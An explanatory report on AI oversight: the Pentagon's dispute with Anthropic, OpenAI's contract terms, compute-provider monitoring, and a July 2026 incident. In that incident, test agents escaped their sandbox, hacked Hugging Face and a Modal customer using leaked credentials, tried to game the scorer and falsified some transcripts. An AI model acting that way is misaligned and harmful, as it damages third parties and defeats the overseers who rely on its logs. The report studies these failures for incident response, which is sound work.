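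On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. The law in that case covers the risk that someone will sabotage a system "or otherwise manipulate" it. According to the rehearing petition described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", which does not require bad intentions. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the Department considered authorised.

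Anthropic's lack of access means it could not switch Claude off during an operation, but there is still a concern that it would build in a refusal beforehand, and some evidence supports this. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion article, the court record describes Claude refusing some government requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. The government's own tests can find many such refusals before deployment, but they are less likely to find one that depends on a situation the testers did not anticipate.

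Neither ruling has ended the dispute. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*) expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but the September ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using Claude, according to ETV Bharat.

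### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department for classified work and published a summary, *Our agreement with the Department of War*, which claims that OpenAI's contract has better guarantees than Anthropic's original one. The table compares the two arrangements, using court papers for Anthropic and mostly OpenAI's own description for OpenAI.

| | Anthropic, before the designation | OpenAI |
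|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | Partners' platforms, including classified networks | Cloud only, with no copies on devices in the field |
| Who controls the safeguards after deployment | Anthropic has no access; a tool scores prompts but cannot block them | OpenAI runs its own safety systems and decides how they work |
| The developer's staff | Some have clearances, but they cannot log in to the Department's systems | Cleared staff are "in the loop" |
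| Main forbidden uses | Mass surveillance of Americans; lethal autonomous warfare | Mass domestic surveillance; directing autonomous weapons; high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" |

OpenAI may therefore have a source of information that Anthropic lacked. If its safety systems check prompts on the classified network, they could detect a forbidden use as it happens. But a company can run a filter without its staff having the right to read what it catches. "In the loop" could mean anything from helping with installation to reviewing suspicious requests, and OpenAI's knowledge of how the military uses its models depends heavily on which meaning applies.

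Keeping the model in the cloud makes it harder to build into a drone that has to work without a connection. It protects less against other military uses, because a model in a data centre can still send its analysis to people or machines elsewhere. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate contract, according to CDO Magazine.

Google and xAI do not appear to have published comparable terms on monitoring, logs or staff for classified work. Built In reports that they and OpenAI agreed to lift all guardrails for government users on unclassified systems. Those terms may not apply to classified systems.

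### Whether a supplier should check a government's use

A usage policy that the supplier cannot check depends on the customer's honesty. A government's own lawyers and inspectors mainly check whether officials have obeyed the law. Anthropic's two bans were meant to go further than the law, particularly on surveillance. An inspector could therefore approve a use that broke the contract, and Anthropic might never find out unless someone leaked it.

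The Department objects that a supplier with access to the logs gains influence over military decisions. The supplier could learn about an operation in advance, object to it, and threaten to withdraw its model. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the Department. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, then wrote that operational control belonged to the president and the Department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. Keeping a copy of the logs at the supplier would also give foreign spies another target.

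This objection is strongest against live access. Cleared reviewers who examined a sample of prompts months later could not stop an operation, but they would still learn secrets, and the supplier could use their findings in the next contract negotiation. The supplier's case is also stronger for some bans than for others. A few prompts might show that someone was using Claude to select targets, whereas mass surveillance might show up only across thousands of ordinary-looking searches.

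The two sides have already tried some compromises. The government tests Claude before deployment and approves its updates, which protects the Department from unwanted changes but gives Anthropic no information about how the model is used. OpenAI's cleared staff could give the company more information, depending on what they are allowed to read and report.

Claude Gov's risk scores could support another compromise. A cleared inspector outside the unit that uses the model could read the highest-scoring prompts and tell the developer only whether the Department had kept to the contract. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards gives business customers a similar role. Both arrangements are weakened because the reviewer works for the organisation under review. Independent auditors with clearances might be more credible, but the Department would have to let them see its operations.

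The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. A duty to report incidents would not solve the problem by itself, because a supplier can report only what it can see or what its customer tells it.

If the supplier and the government cannot agree on any form of checking, they can stop working together. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier, and Anthropic accepts that the Department may choose its own contractors. The Department would then have to agree with the next developer on who may see the logs.

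## Security incidents that cross several companies

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out tasks with little human direction. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit software flaws, and had reduced its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. The agents escaped from the test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems by combining software flaws with login credentials that others had left exposed.

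Hugging Face noticed the attack first but could not tell who was responsible. OpenAI had logged its agents' actions but did not learn that they had attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended. Three other companies were involved: Modal, a cloud company whose customer's machine the agents used; JFrog, which makes a program that OpenAI ran in its test environment; and a storage service that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1".

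### Warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents had accessed the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using such a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop.

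On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the JFrog program, and it went down. The next day, responders found evidence that somebody had gained administrator access to it. They took it offline, and on 6 July OpenAI reported a flaw in the program to JFrog. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

The leaders who handled that outage did not know about the message board, although two groups of colleagues had already seen it. The information failed to spread within OpenAI before the company had any reason to warn another. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes them as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

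JFrog heard about the flaw within a day of its discovery, probably because security teams have long reported flaws to the software's maker. OpenAI had no equally settled routine for reporting agents that ignored the limits of a test. Hugging Face would have been one company to warn, because on 26 May agents doing unrelated research had used its customers' exposed credentials to create files on its platform. It is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI knew this at the time, and OpenAI has found no evidence connecting the May incident to the July attack.

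### From the attack to its source

The agents regained internet access on 8 July. By 9 July they were running code on a Modal customer's machine, and from 11 to 13 July they were inside Hugging Face's production systems, where they ran commands on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with AI-assisted monitoring, closed the flaws and replaced the stolen credentials. By 16 July, when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it had also reported the attack to law enforcement. The company knew that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack, but not which model powered it. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or a freely downloadable model without restrictions. The attack actually came from a developer's own test, a possibility the company had not raised.

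OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference. The two companies were therefore discussing the attack on Hugging Face at least three days before either knew that OpenAI had developed the attacker.

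On 19 July an alert at OpenAI flagged unusual use of accounts in its research systems. Within about five and a half hours, responders had begun to stop the ExploitGym runs, but they had no evidence yet that Hugging Face was involved. On 20 July they searched the files that the agents had stored at Organization 1 and found Hugging Face credentials, so they contacted Hugging Face to have them cancelled.

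Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them in response to the attack on its own systems. Its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same Organization 1 account. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) also reports that OpenAI did not see the connection until this exchange.

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced its role and wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is accurate for the activity on OpenAI's own systems, but the 19 July alert had not revealed the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI needed Hugging Face's answer to connect the two.

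The delay also harmed OpenAI. After Hugging Face had ended the intrusion on its side, agents continued to attack OpenAI's own research systems, and on 19 July they gained full administrator access to one cluster. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely on the day it made the connection. If Hugging Face had known whom to call on 13 July, OpenAI might have stopped the tests before the agents gained that access.

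### OpenAI's objection to the press account

Much of this sequence first became public through unnamed sources. On 25 July, Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not noticed the attack until well after Hugging Face had contained it and called the FBI. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the article contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when Reuters asked what they were.

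OpenAI's technical report, published a month later, supports the article's main claim but differs on two smaller points. Reuters' sources dated the companies' first communication about the attack to around 20 July, whereas OpenAI dates its customer enquiry to 17 July. The sources also placed the first escape attempt around 9 July, but by OpenAI's account the agents had reached the internet on 8 July. Reuters estimated that at least a week passed between the first troubling behaviour and OpenAI's discovery of its own role. By OpenAI's dates, the gap was closer to two months.

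The evidence for who knew what inside OpenAI still comes largely from OpenAI itself. The company hired CrowdStrike, a security firm, to check its main findings, and invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, to study the agents' behaviour. Those researchers did not examine how OpenAI had run its investigation. The dates involving Hugging Face are better supported, because its co-founder Thomas Wolf separately told Reuters when the intrusion happened and when the companies first spoke.

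### The evidence at each company

OpenAI had by far the fullest record. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. It reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

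This record probably contained enough to identify the source without help. In reasoning that OpenAI later published, one agent wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token". But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and nobody had read the relevant transcripts. People familiar with its practices told Reuters that employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the data from simultaneous tests. A search for Hugging Face's name on 17 July might have exposed the attack, but it would also have returned harmless matches because developers routinely use the site.

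Automatic monitoring could have done some of this reading. OpenAI's report states that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe, but they were not running in these tests. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that he considered analysing agents' logs a basic part of monitoring and did not understand why frontier developers had failed to do it.

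Hugging Face, by contrast, knew in detail what the attacker had done but not who the attacker was. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian quotes the company's account of how it reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The evidence came from its own servers and from logs it recovered from the machine at Modal while stopping the attack. Even with both sets of logs, Hugging Face described the attacker as a single autonomous agent, and only OpenAI's transcripts showed that hundreds of agents had taken part.

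The server name that Hugging Face found was a possible clue, but it is unclear when the company found it or whether the name alone would have revealed the server's owner. Most of the other traces led to intermediaries, because the agents had worked through ordinary web services and other people's accounts.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company then used GLM-5.2, a downloadable model that it ran on its own machines, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs away from any outside company. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives security teams wider access to its models.

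Modal and Organization 1 were less able to notice anything. The Modal customer's machine was meant to run code sent by other people, so more code would not have looked strange. It also required no login, so there was no user name to check. At Organization 1, the agents used a real user's credentials, and their uploads may have looked like that user's work. JFrog probably had no record of the activity, because OpenAI ran the program on its own servers.

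### The exposed sandbox at Modal

The public learned Modal's name only on 28 July, from Modal itself. That day Hugging Face published its timeline, which mentioned a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) at an unnamed provider, and OpenAI posted an update about four accounts at four unnamed services. Akshat Bubna, Modal's chief technology officer, then identified his company in an interview with Reuters and confirmed the account to Axios, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

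Bubna stressed that nobody had broken into Modal itself. In Reuters' *OpenAI rogue agent compromised customer at second tech firm* (2026), Modal explains that a customer had published an endpoint, an internet address that accepts requests from other programs, without requiring a login. Anyone who found it could run code in the customer's sandbox. In its technical report, OpenAI also says the agents did not compromise the platform, though it relies partly on Modal's own confirmation.

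The agents used one Modal customer's open endpoint, so that customer was responsible for closing it and for warning anyone whose data was in the sandbox. This follows the usual division of security duties between a cloud company and its customers. If the agents had broken into Modal's platform, every Modal customer might have been at risk, and Modal would have had to warn them all.

In practice, that customer may have been the last to find out. OpenAI could see from its logs that its agents had used a sandbox at Modal, but did not necessarily know whose it was. Hugging Face knew that the attack had come through the sandbox. Modal could look up the customer, but had little reason to do so until somebody told it about the attack. So OpenAI or Hugging Face had to warn Modal before Modal could warn the customer.

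There is a good argument for making the agents' developer responsible for starting that chain. Only OpenAI could list every outside service its agents had used, including those where they left no visible damage. Hugging Face could identify only the services that appeared in the attack on it. But a developer can't warn anyone about an attack it hasn't noticed, so victims also need a way to reach the developer.

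OpenAI said on 28 July that it would continue to notify the owners of affected services directly. It did not publish the dates of the notices. The agents had used one of the four accounts to relay traffic and another to store data, and had only read from the other two. OpenAI also mentioned a few accounts that its agents had accessed in other tests.

Private notice avoids bad publicity for companies whose own systems were sound and avoids drawing other attackers to accounts that are still exposed. But other Modal customers with open endpoints did not see the warning, so they could not learn from it.

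The customer's identity remained unclear. *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, links the sandbox to CyberGym, an earlier test by the Berkeley researchers who developed ExploitGym. One of them, Jingxuan He, said he did not know who had set up the sandbox. *OpenAI’s rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms* (Stanciuc, 2026) names the test as ExploitGym, but OpenAI's later report also refers to CyberGym.

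### How long the warnings took

The table compares the delays in these cases and two others from 2026. For the JFrog flaw, the affected party is JFrog itself.

| Case | Event | Discovery by the developer | Notice to the affected party | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in JFrog's program | 26 June | 5 July | 6 July | By 5 August |
| Modal customer's sandbox | 9 July | Unknown | Unknown | 28 July |
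| Account at Organization 1 | 9–13 July | 19–20 July | Unknown | 28 July, without the service's name |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July, after Hugging Face had found the attack itself | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Tests with Irregular (Anthropic, Meta, Google) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August or earlier | Unknown | 10 September |

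OpenAI told Hugging Face about its role in the intrusion the same day it discovered the connection. Nearly all the delay came in the nine days between the start of the intrusion and that discovery. A rule requiring developers to report a known attack within 24 hours would therefore have changed little. Better monitoring of the tests, or a quicker exchange of evidence after 16 July, would have saved more time.

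Unusually for a victim, Hugging Face had the staff and computing power to analyse an AI-driven attack. It disclosed the intrusion four days before OpenAI knew about its own part in it. A smaller organisation might not have noticed the attack, and would then have depended on OpenAI to find it.

The event involving the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was disclosed 84 days after it occurred. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face intrusion ten days after the intrusion began.

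The tests with Irregular added an outside contractor to the chain of companies. If a contractor runs a test on its own machines, it may hold the logs of what the model did while the developer holds the training records. Each would need the other's data to explain an incident, and their contract would have to settle which of them warns a victim. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI has said incidents involving Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute were separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

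### The records an investigation needs

A year before the attack, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, had proposed a list of the information that investigators of such incidents would need. They borrowed their approach from fields such as aviation, where investigators look for a chain of causes that runs from an organisation's practices to one person's mistake. For AI agents, they divide the causes into three groups:

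- **System factors** come from how a developer built the agent. They include its training data and methods, its standing instructions, and the software that connects the model to its tools.
- **Contextual factors** come from the situation, such as an unclear task, a faulty tool or a web page with malicious instructions.
- **Cognitive errors** are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts.

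To find out which of these contributed to an incident, an investigator needs activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the tools the agent used. Public incident databases rarely contain such material because they depend on voluntary reports, and companies usually leave out sensitive records such as an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works.

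The activity logs, especially the agents' written reasoning, mattered a great deal in July. Hugging Face had only the agents' actions and had to infer their purpose. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's conclusion that the agents were trying to cheat on the test and had inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions. Wijk and colleagues agreed about the cheating, but found that the agents' reasoning suggested they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers.

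The reasoning also revealed a mistaken assumption that server logs could not have shown. Many agents had already worked out the code they needed to pass, but because they had used a shortcut, they assumed the scorer would check their method and disqualify them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check methods, so the attack could not have improved their results.

However, the logs were not completely reliable. The agents had looked for ways to falsify their transcripts because they expected the scorer to read them. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The data also lacked a small share of the agents' communication, and was so large that the researchers had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. An investigator therefore also needs a copy of the logs that the agents can't change, and independent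 records to compare it with. Hugging Face's server logs could provide such records for the attack itself.

System documentation helped explain why the agents were so persistent. OpenAI had trained the main model to keep working on difficult problems and to collaborate with other agents. It later reviewed the training records and found that attempts to probe hidden files and system settings had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to this model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that training then reinforced this behaviour. Neither Hugging Face nor Modal could have discovered this from its own data.

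Outside investigators saw only part of this material. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, and their remit did not cover the incidents during training. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts but could remove non-public information from their published report. It also limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. They state that the company removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they estimate was worth about $400,000. They also acknowledge that they made some editorial decisions partly out of concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

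After the attack, Delangue asked OpenAI to release redacted traces of the agents' activity. Thirty excerpts are enough to illustrate the researchers' findings but too few for another company to check them.

Information about tools and tasks was the third item on the list, and several companies had to supply it. JFrog worked with OpenAI to reproduce the flaws in JFrog's program and test the repairs. The ExploitGym tasks were also part of the explanation. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the attack, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some of them were impossible, which the test's creators had not intended. The creators did not help run OpenAI's test, so they would not have known how agents reacted to such tasks unless OpenAI told them.

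The list covers most of what investigators needed to explain the attack. The companies worked out whose agents were responsible from much simpler data: a few matching credentials, a server name and an account name. None of this data revealed the agents' reasoning or OpenAI's training methods. If the two companies had compared these details when they were in contact on 17 July, they could have made the connection three days earlier.

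Security teams often publish such details after an attack so that other companies can search their own logs for them. Hugging Face extracted them from its logs but left them out of its 16 July disclosure. It had reason to be cautious, since the storage account belonged to an innocent user and some credentials might still have worked. Sharing the details privately among developers and hosting companies would have avoided most of that risk, but OpenAI would still have had to consider that the attacker might be its own model.

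OpenAI is writing a procedure for agents that exceed their limits. It defines when staff must escalate a warning and who decides on notices to affected parties. This addresses the failures of May and June, when warnings did not reach the right people. It would help less when a case begins with a victim that has thousands of log entries and does not know which developer to contact, as happened to Hugging Face in this incident.

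## Cloud providers as reporters on their customers

Compute providers know who pays for the machines they rent out, even if the victim of an attack doesn't know whose machines were used. Researchers and the US government have proposed that providers keep records about their large AI customers and pass on some of those records. A government could then learn about a very large training run even if the developer did not disclose it.

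### Know-your-customer checks

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) propose a scheme modeled on banking rules. American banks have to identify their customers, find out who controls a company that opens an account, and report suspicious activity to the government. Egan and Heim want compute providers to do the same for customers who use enough computing power to train a frontier model. They suggest an initial threshold near the amount used for GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time, so that the scheme would cover only a handful of customers.

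For each of these customers, the provider would:

- record the company's registration, directors and owners, and check them against government registries;
- ask in general terms what the computing power is for, and whether the customer rents it on to anyone else;
- watch for use that doesn't fit the stated purpose;
- keep records of the access it granted or refused;
- report customers who match a "high-risk" profile, for example because they are on a US sanctions list, cannot explain their funding, or want far more computing power than existing leading models needed.

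Most of this information would stay with the provider unless an investigator asked for it. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can estimate a customer's total compute use without looking at its data. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cutting off any customer that reaches it without completing the checks. They expect few surprises, because customers normally negotiate orders of this size with a sales team in advance.

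They also prefer this approach to a ban on renting chips to Chinese companies. A seller can't take back an exported chip, whereas a provider can end a rental at any time.

Banking also shows how such a scheme can fail. From 1972 to 1985, US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Some customers then began splitting their transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit, a practice known as structuring.

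### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues later described four roles that a compute provider could play in regulation:

- **Securer:** it protects the developer's models and data from theft.
- **Record keeper:** it stores information about who used its machines and how much.
- **Verifier:** it checks what customers report about themselves, for example whether a developer that claims to have trained several small models in fact trained one large one.
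- **Enforcer:** it limits or cuts off a customer's access.

Providers already do much of the first two for their own business reasons. Verification is harder because they would have to judge their customers, and enforcement would cost them revenue. A provider can easily close an account, but it can't block a particular model without seeing the customer's code.

Heim and colleagues also expect good records to help investigators trace an incident to its source, but this would not always work. In the attack on Hugging Face, Modal's customer records would have identified the company that left its sandbox open, not OpenAI, whose agents used the sandbox without logging in.

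### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues reviewed the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them. The table summarises what they found.

| Data | What it helps to show | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Type and number of accelerators, hours rented | The most computing power the customer could have used | Hardly, because the bill depends on it |
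| Power use | How busy the machines are | Yes, but the job becomes less efficient |
| Traffic between servers | Which servers are working on the same job, and what kind of job it is | Yes, probably at a similar cost |
| Activity inside each server | A closer estimate of the work done; only some providers collect this | Yes, probably at a similar cost |
| Code, training data and settings | Which model it is and what it learned from | Providers normally can't inspect these |

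A large training run looks different from a service that answers users. In training, tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate for weeks, exchange data in regular patterns, and communicate little with the internet, whereas a service has to receive requests and send back answers.

Evidence that software can recognise these patterns reliably is still indirect. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that was 95% accurate on a public set of more than 3,000 jobs, but it distinguished between ten kinds of AI model, not between training and serving. The researchers who collected the data had also run most of the jobs themselves, on fewer kinds of hardware than a commercial cloud has.

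Even 95% accuracy may be too low for reports to a government. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs, and 10 of them are training runs that it must report. With a 5% error rate in both directions, the software would correctly flag nine or ten jobs and wrongly flag about 50. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that providers ask customers to declare what they are doing and use the software to decide which declarations to check.

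### Estimating the size of a training run

The estimate itself is a simple multiplication:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

An operation is one addition or multiplication. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. It is well below 100% because chips wait for data and for each other.

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can perform up to 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in a 16-bit format common in training. At 40% utilisation, the total is about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

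The provider knows from its bills how many chips the customer rented and for how long, but it may have to guess the utilisation. It can measure utilisation if it can read the counters inside the chips. If it rents out bare machines and the customer controls all the software, it may have only power and network data, and power use doesn't rise in exact proportion to the work done. The table shows the result for three levels of utilisation, and what each provider would see if the customer split the work equally among four providers.

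| Utilisation | Total operations | Operations at each of four providers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 0.38 × 10²⁵ |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 0.77 × 10²⁵ |
| 50% | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 0.96 × 10²⁵ |

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and places extra duties on its developer. All three totals exceed that threshold, so a single provider could tell that the customer had crossed it without knowing the exact utilisation. For a customer with 4,000 chips, however, the range would be 0.6 to 1.5 × 10²⁵, and the provider could not tell.

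A customer's total can also exceed the computing power used for a single training run. Egan and Heim note that developers repeat and refine their work, so they may use two to four times as much computing power as the training itself needs. If the 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations included all of that work, the training itself could have taken 0.8 to 1.5 × 10²⁵.

The total a provider reports also depends on the assumed speed of the chip. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching 10²⁶ operations in 90 days takes about 60,000 H100s at 34% utilisation. With the peak speed used here, about 38,000 would be enough. A regulator would therefore have to specify the speed as well as the threshold, or two providers could report different totals for identical rentals.

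### A run split among several providers

With four providers, none would see the customer cross the EU threshold at any of the three levels of utilisation. At 40% utilisation, each would see about 0.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, all four would get the 50% warning around day 59, but none would get the 80% warning.

The customer may not be trying to hide anything. Anthropic, for example, already spreads its work across several suppliers for commercial reasons.

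Heim and colleagues consider deliberate splitting difficult for the largest models. They assume a threshold just above the size of existing models, and a next generation that needs about ten times as much computing power. To stay under the threshold, a developer would need more than ten providers with enough suitable chips, and few such providers exist. This argument is weaker when a run is only three times the threshold, as in the example, because four providers are enough.

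Providers could detect more of these cases by comparing records, but US competition law may restrict what competitors tell each other about their customers. US authorities have said that well-designed sharing of cyber threat information is unlikely to be a problem, and Egan and Heim want similar guidance for computing power. They also suggest private set intersection, which lets two companies find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the others. This would work only if the customer used the same identity with both companies or both had traced its accounts to the same owner.

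### American rules from 2024 to 2026

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. On 29 January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry this out. According to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, the rule would have required cloud companies to run customer identification programmes similar to those in other industries. According to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024), it would also have covered foreign resellers of American cloud services and allowed the Commerce Secretary to grant exemptions or restrict customers from particular countries.

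Lu (2025) writes in *Compute Monitoring*, a Harvard law journal article, that a report would have disclosed the existence of the training run and the customer's name, address, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. The proposal did not explain how a provider was supposed to know what a model could do.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The proposal kept part of its legal basis because it also relied on an order from the end of Trump's first term about identifying foreign cloud customers. But the AI law database AGORA lists it as not enacted in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry that draws on a copy from March 2025, and no final version appears to have followed.

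Later measures have focused on China's access to American chips. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to companies that use chips over the internet without owning them. The House passed it, but the Senate had not by November 2026. The Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). One of its sponsors said it would give companies "the legal clarity they need" to report, which suggests that some are unsure whether they may do so now.

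The Commerce Department went further on 16 November 2026 with a rule that took effect immediately. Data centres outside the United States must identify their end users if they serve companies from countries such as China, Russia, Iran and Cuba, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The rule also requires additional licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk that buyers will pass the chips on.

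Nvidia has introduced its own rule that it will no longer sell AI chips to buyers that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. To apply the rule, Nvidia has to learn who its customers' customers are, which it would not normally know from a sale.

None of these measures requires a cloud company to tell the US government when an American developer trains a very large model on machines in the United States. Under Biden's order, developers had to report such runs themselves. Heim and colleagues wanted providers to check those reports, but the order did not require this.

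### Lost and diverted chips

Buyers can also divert chips by sending them on to a country or company that export rules bar from receiving them. The buyer has good reason to conceal where the chips went. The seller has a record of the sale but may not find out what happened afterwards.

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, shows how slowly this information can reach the seller and the government. US authorities suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. According to The Korea Times, the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and requested records from Nvidia in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. US agents and Singapore police also inspected the company's sites, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head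 of Megaspeed.

Megaspeed also rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. A shipping record could help show whether a chip went to China, but only the data centre's customer records would show that a Chinese company was using a chip in Malaysia.

Sales figures can suggest that chips are being diverted, but they can't prove it. According to a JPMorgan analysis cited by NDTV Profit, the share of Nvidia's revenue billed to Singapore addresses rose from 8% to 22% in the years after US export controls began. Nvidia stopped publishing the figure in July 2025. A company may have its invoices sent to Singapore and legally install the chips elsewhere, so the rise alone doesn't show how many chips were diverted.

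One remedy, which Heim and colleagues mention as a way to check on compute providers, is a chip registry in which companies would report every sale and transfer of advanced chips. Inspectors could pick serial numbers at random and ask to see the chips. If 5% of the chips are missing, checking 60 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Inspectors would still need to confirm that the serial numbers were genuine, and the owner could claim that missing chips had broken and been thrown away, so the registry would also need to include repairs and disposals.

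Chips could also report their own location, and senators are considering proposals on chip tracking. One method measures how quickly a chip responds to a signal. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. A slow response proves little about the chip's location, because ordinary network delay could cause it. The chip would also have to sign its response with a secret key that nobody could copy, or another machine in Singapore could respond for it.

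Existing monitoring software offers weaker evidence. Nvidia might notice when a machine enrolled in Fleet Intelligence stops reporting, but the machine may be switched off or under repair. An operator who planned to divert chips could also leave them out, since enrollment is optional.

Investigators may need all these records for a long time. According to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes*, two senators proposed in August 2026 to extend the time limit for export-control cases from five years to ten, because smuggling operations often take more than five years to uncover and prosecute. A provider that deleted its customer records after three years could give investigators little help in such a case.

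### Constitutional limits

The US Constitution limits what the government can make a cloud company reveal. Lu mainly distinguishes records of how much computing power a customer used from the encrypted data the customer stored or processed.

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but under the third-party doctrine it generally does not protect information that people voluntarily give to a company. In 1979, the Supreme Court applied this doctrine to the telephone numbers a person dials, because the telephone company records them for its own business. Lu argues that courts would probably treat chip-hours and payment details the same way.

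A customer that encrypts its training data and keeps the key has a much stronger claim to privacy. The Supreme Court has given digital records more protection in recent cases about mobile phones, but no court has settled the question for data in the cloud. Orin Kerr, a law professor whom Lu discusses, has argued that encryption alone does not create a right to privacy.

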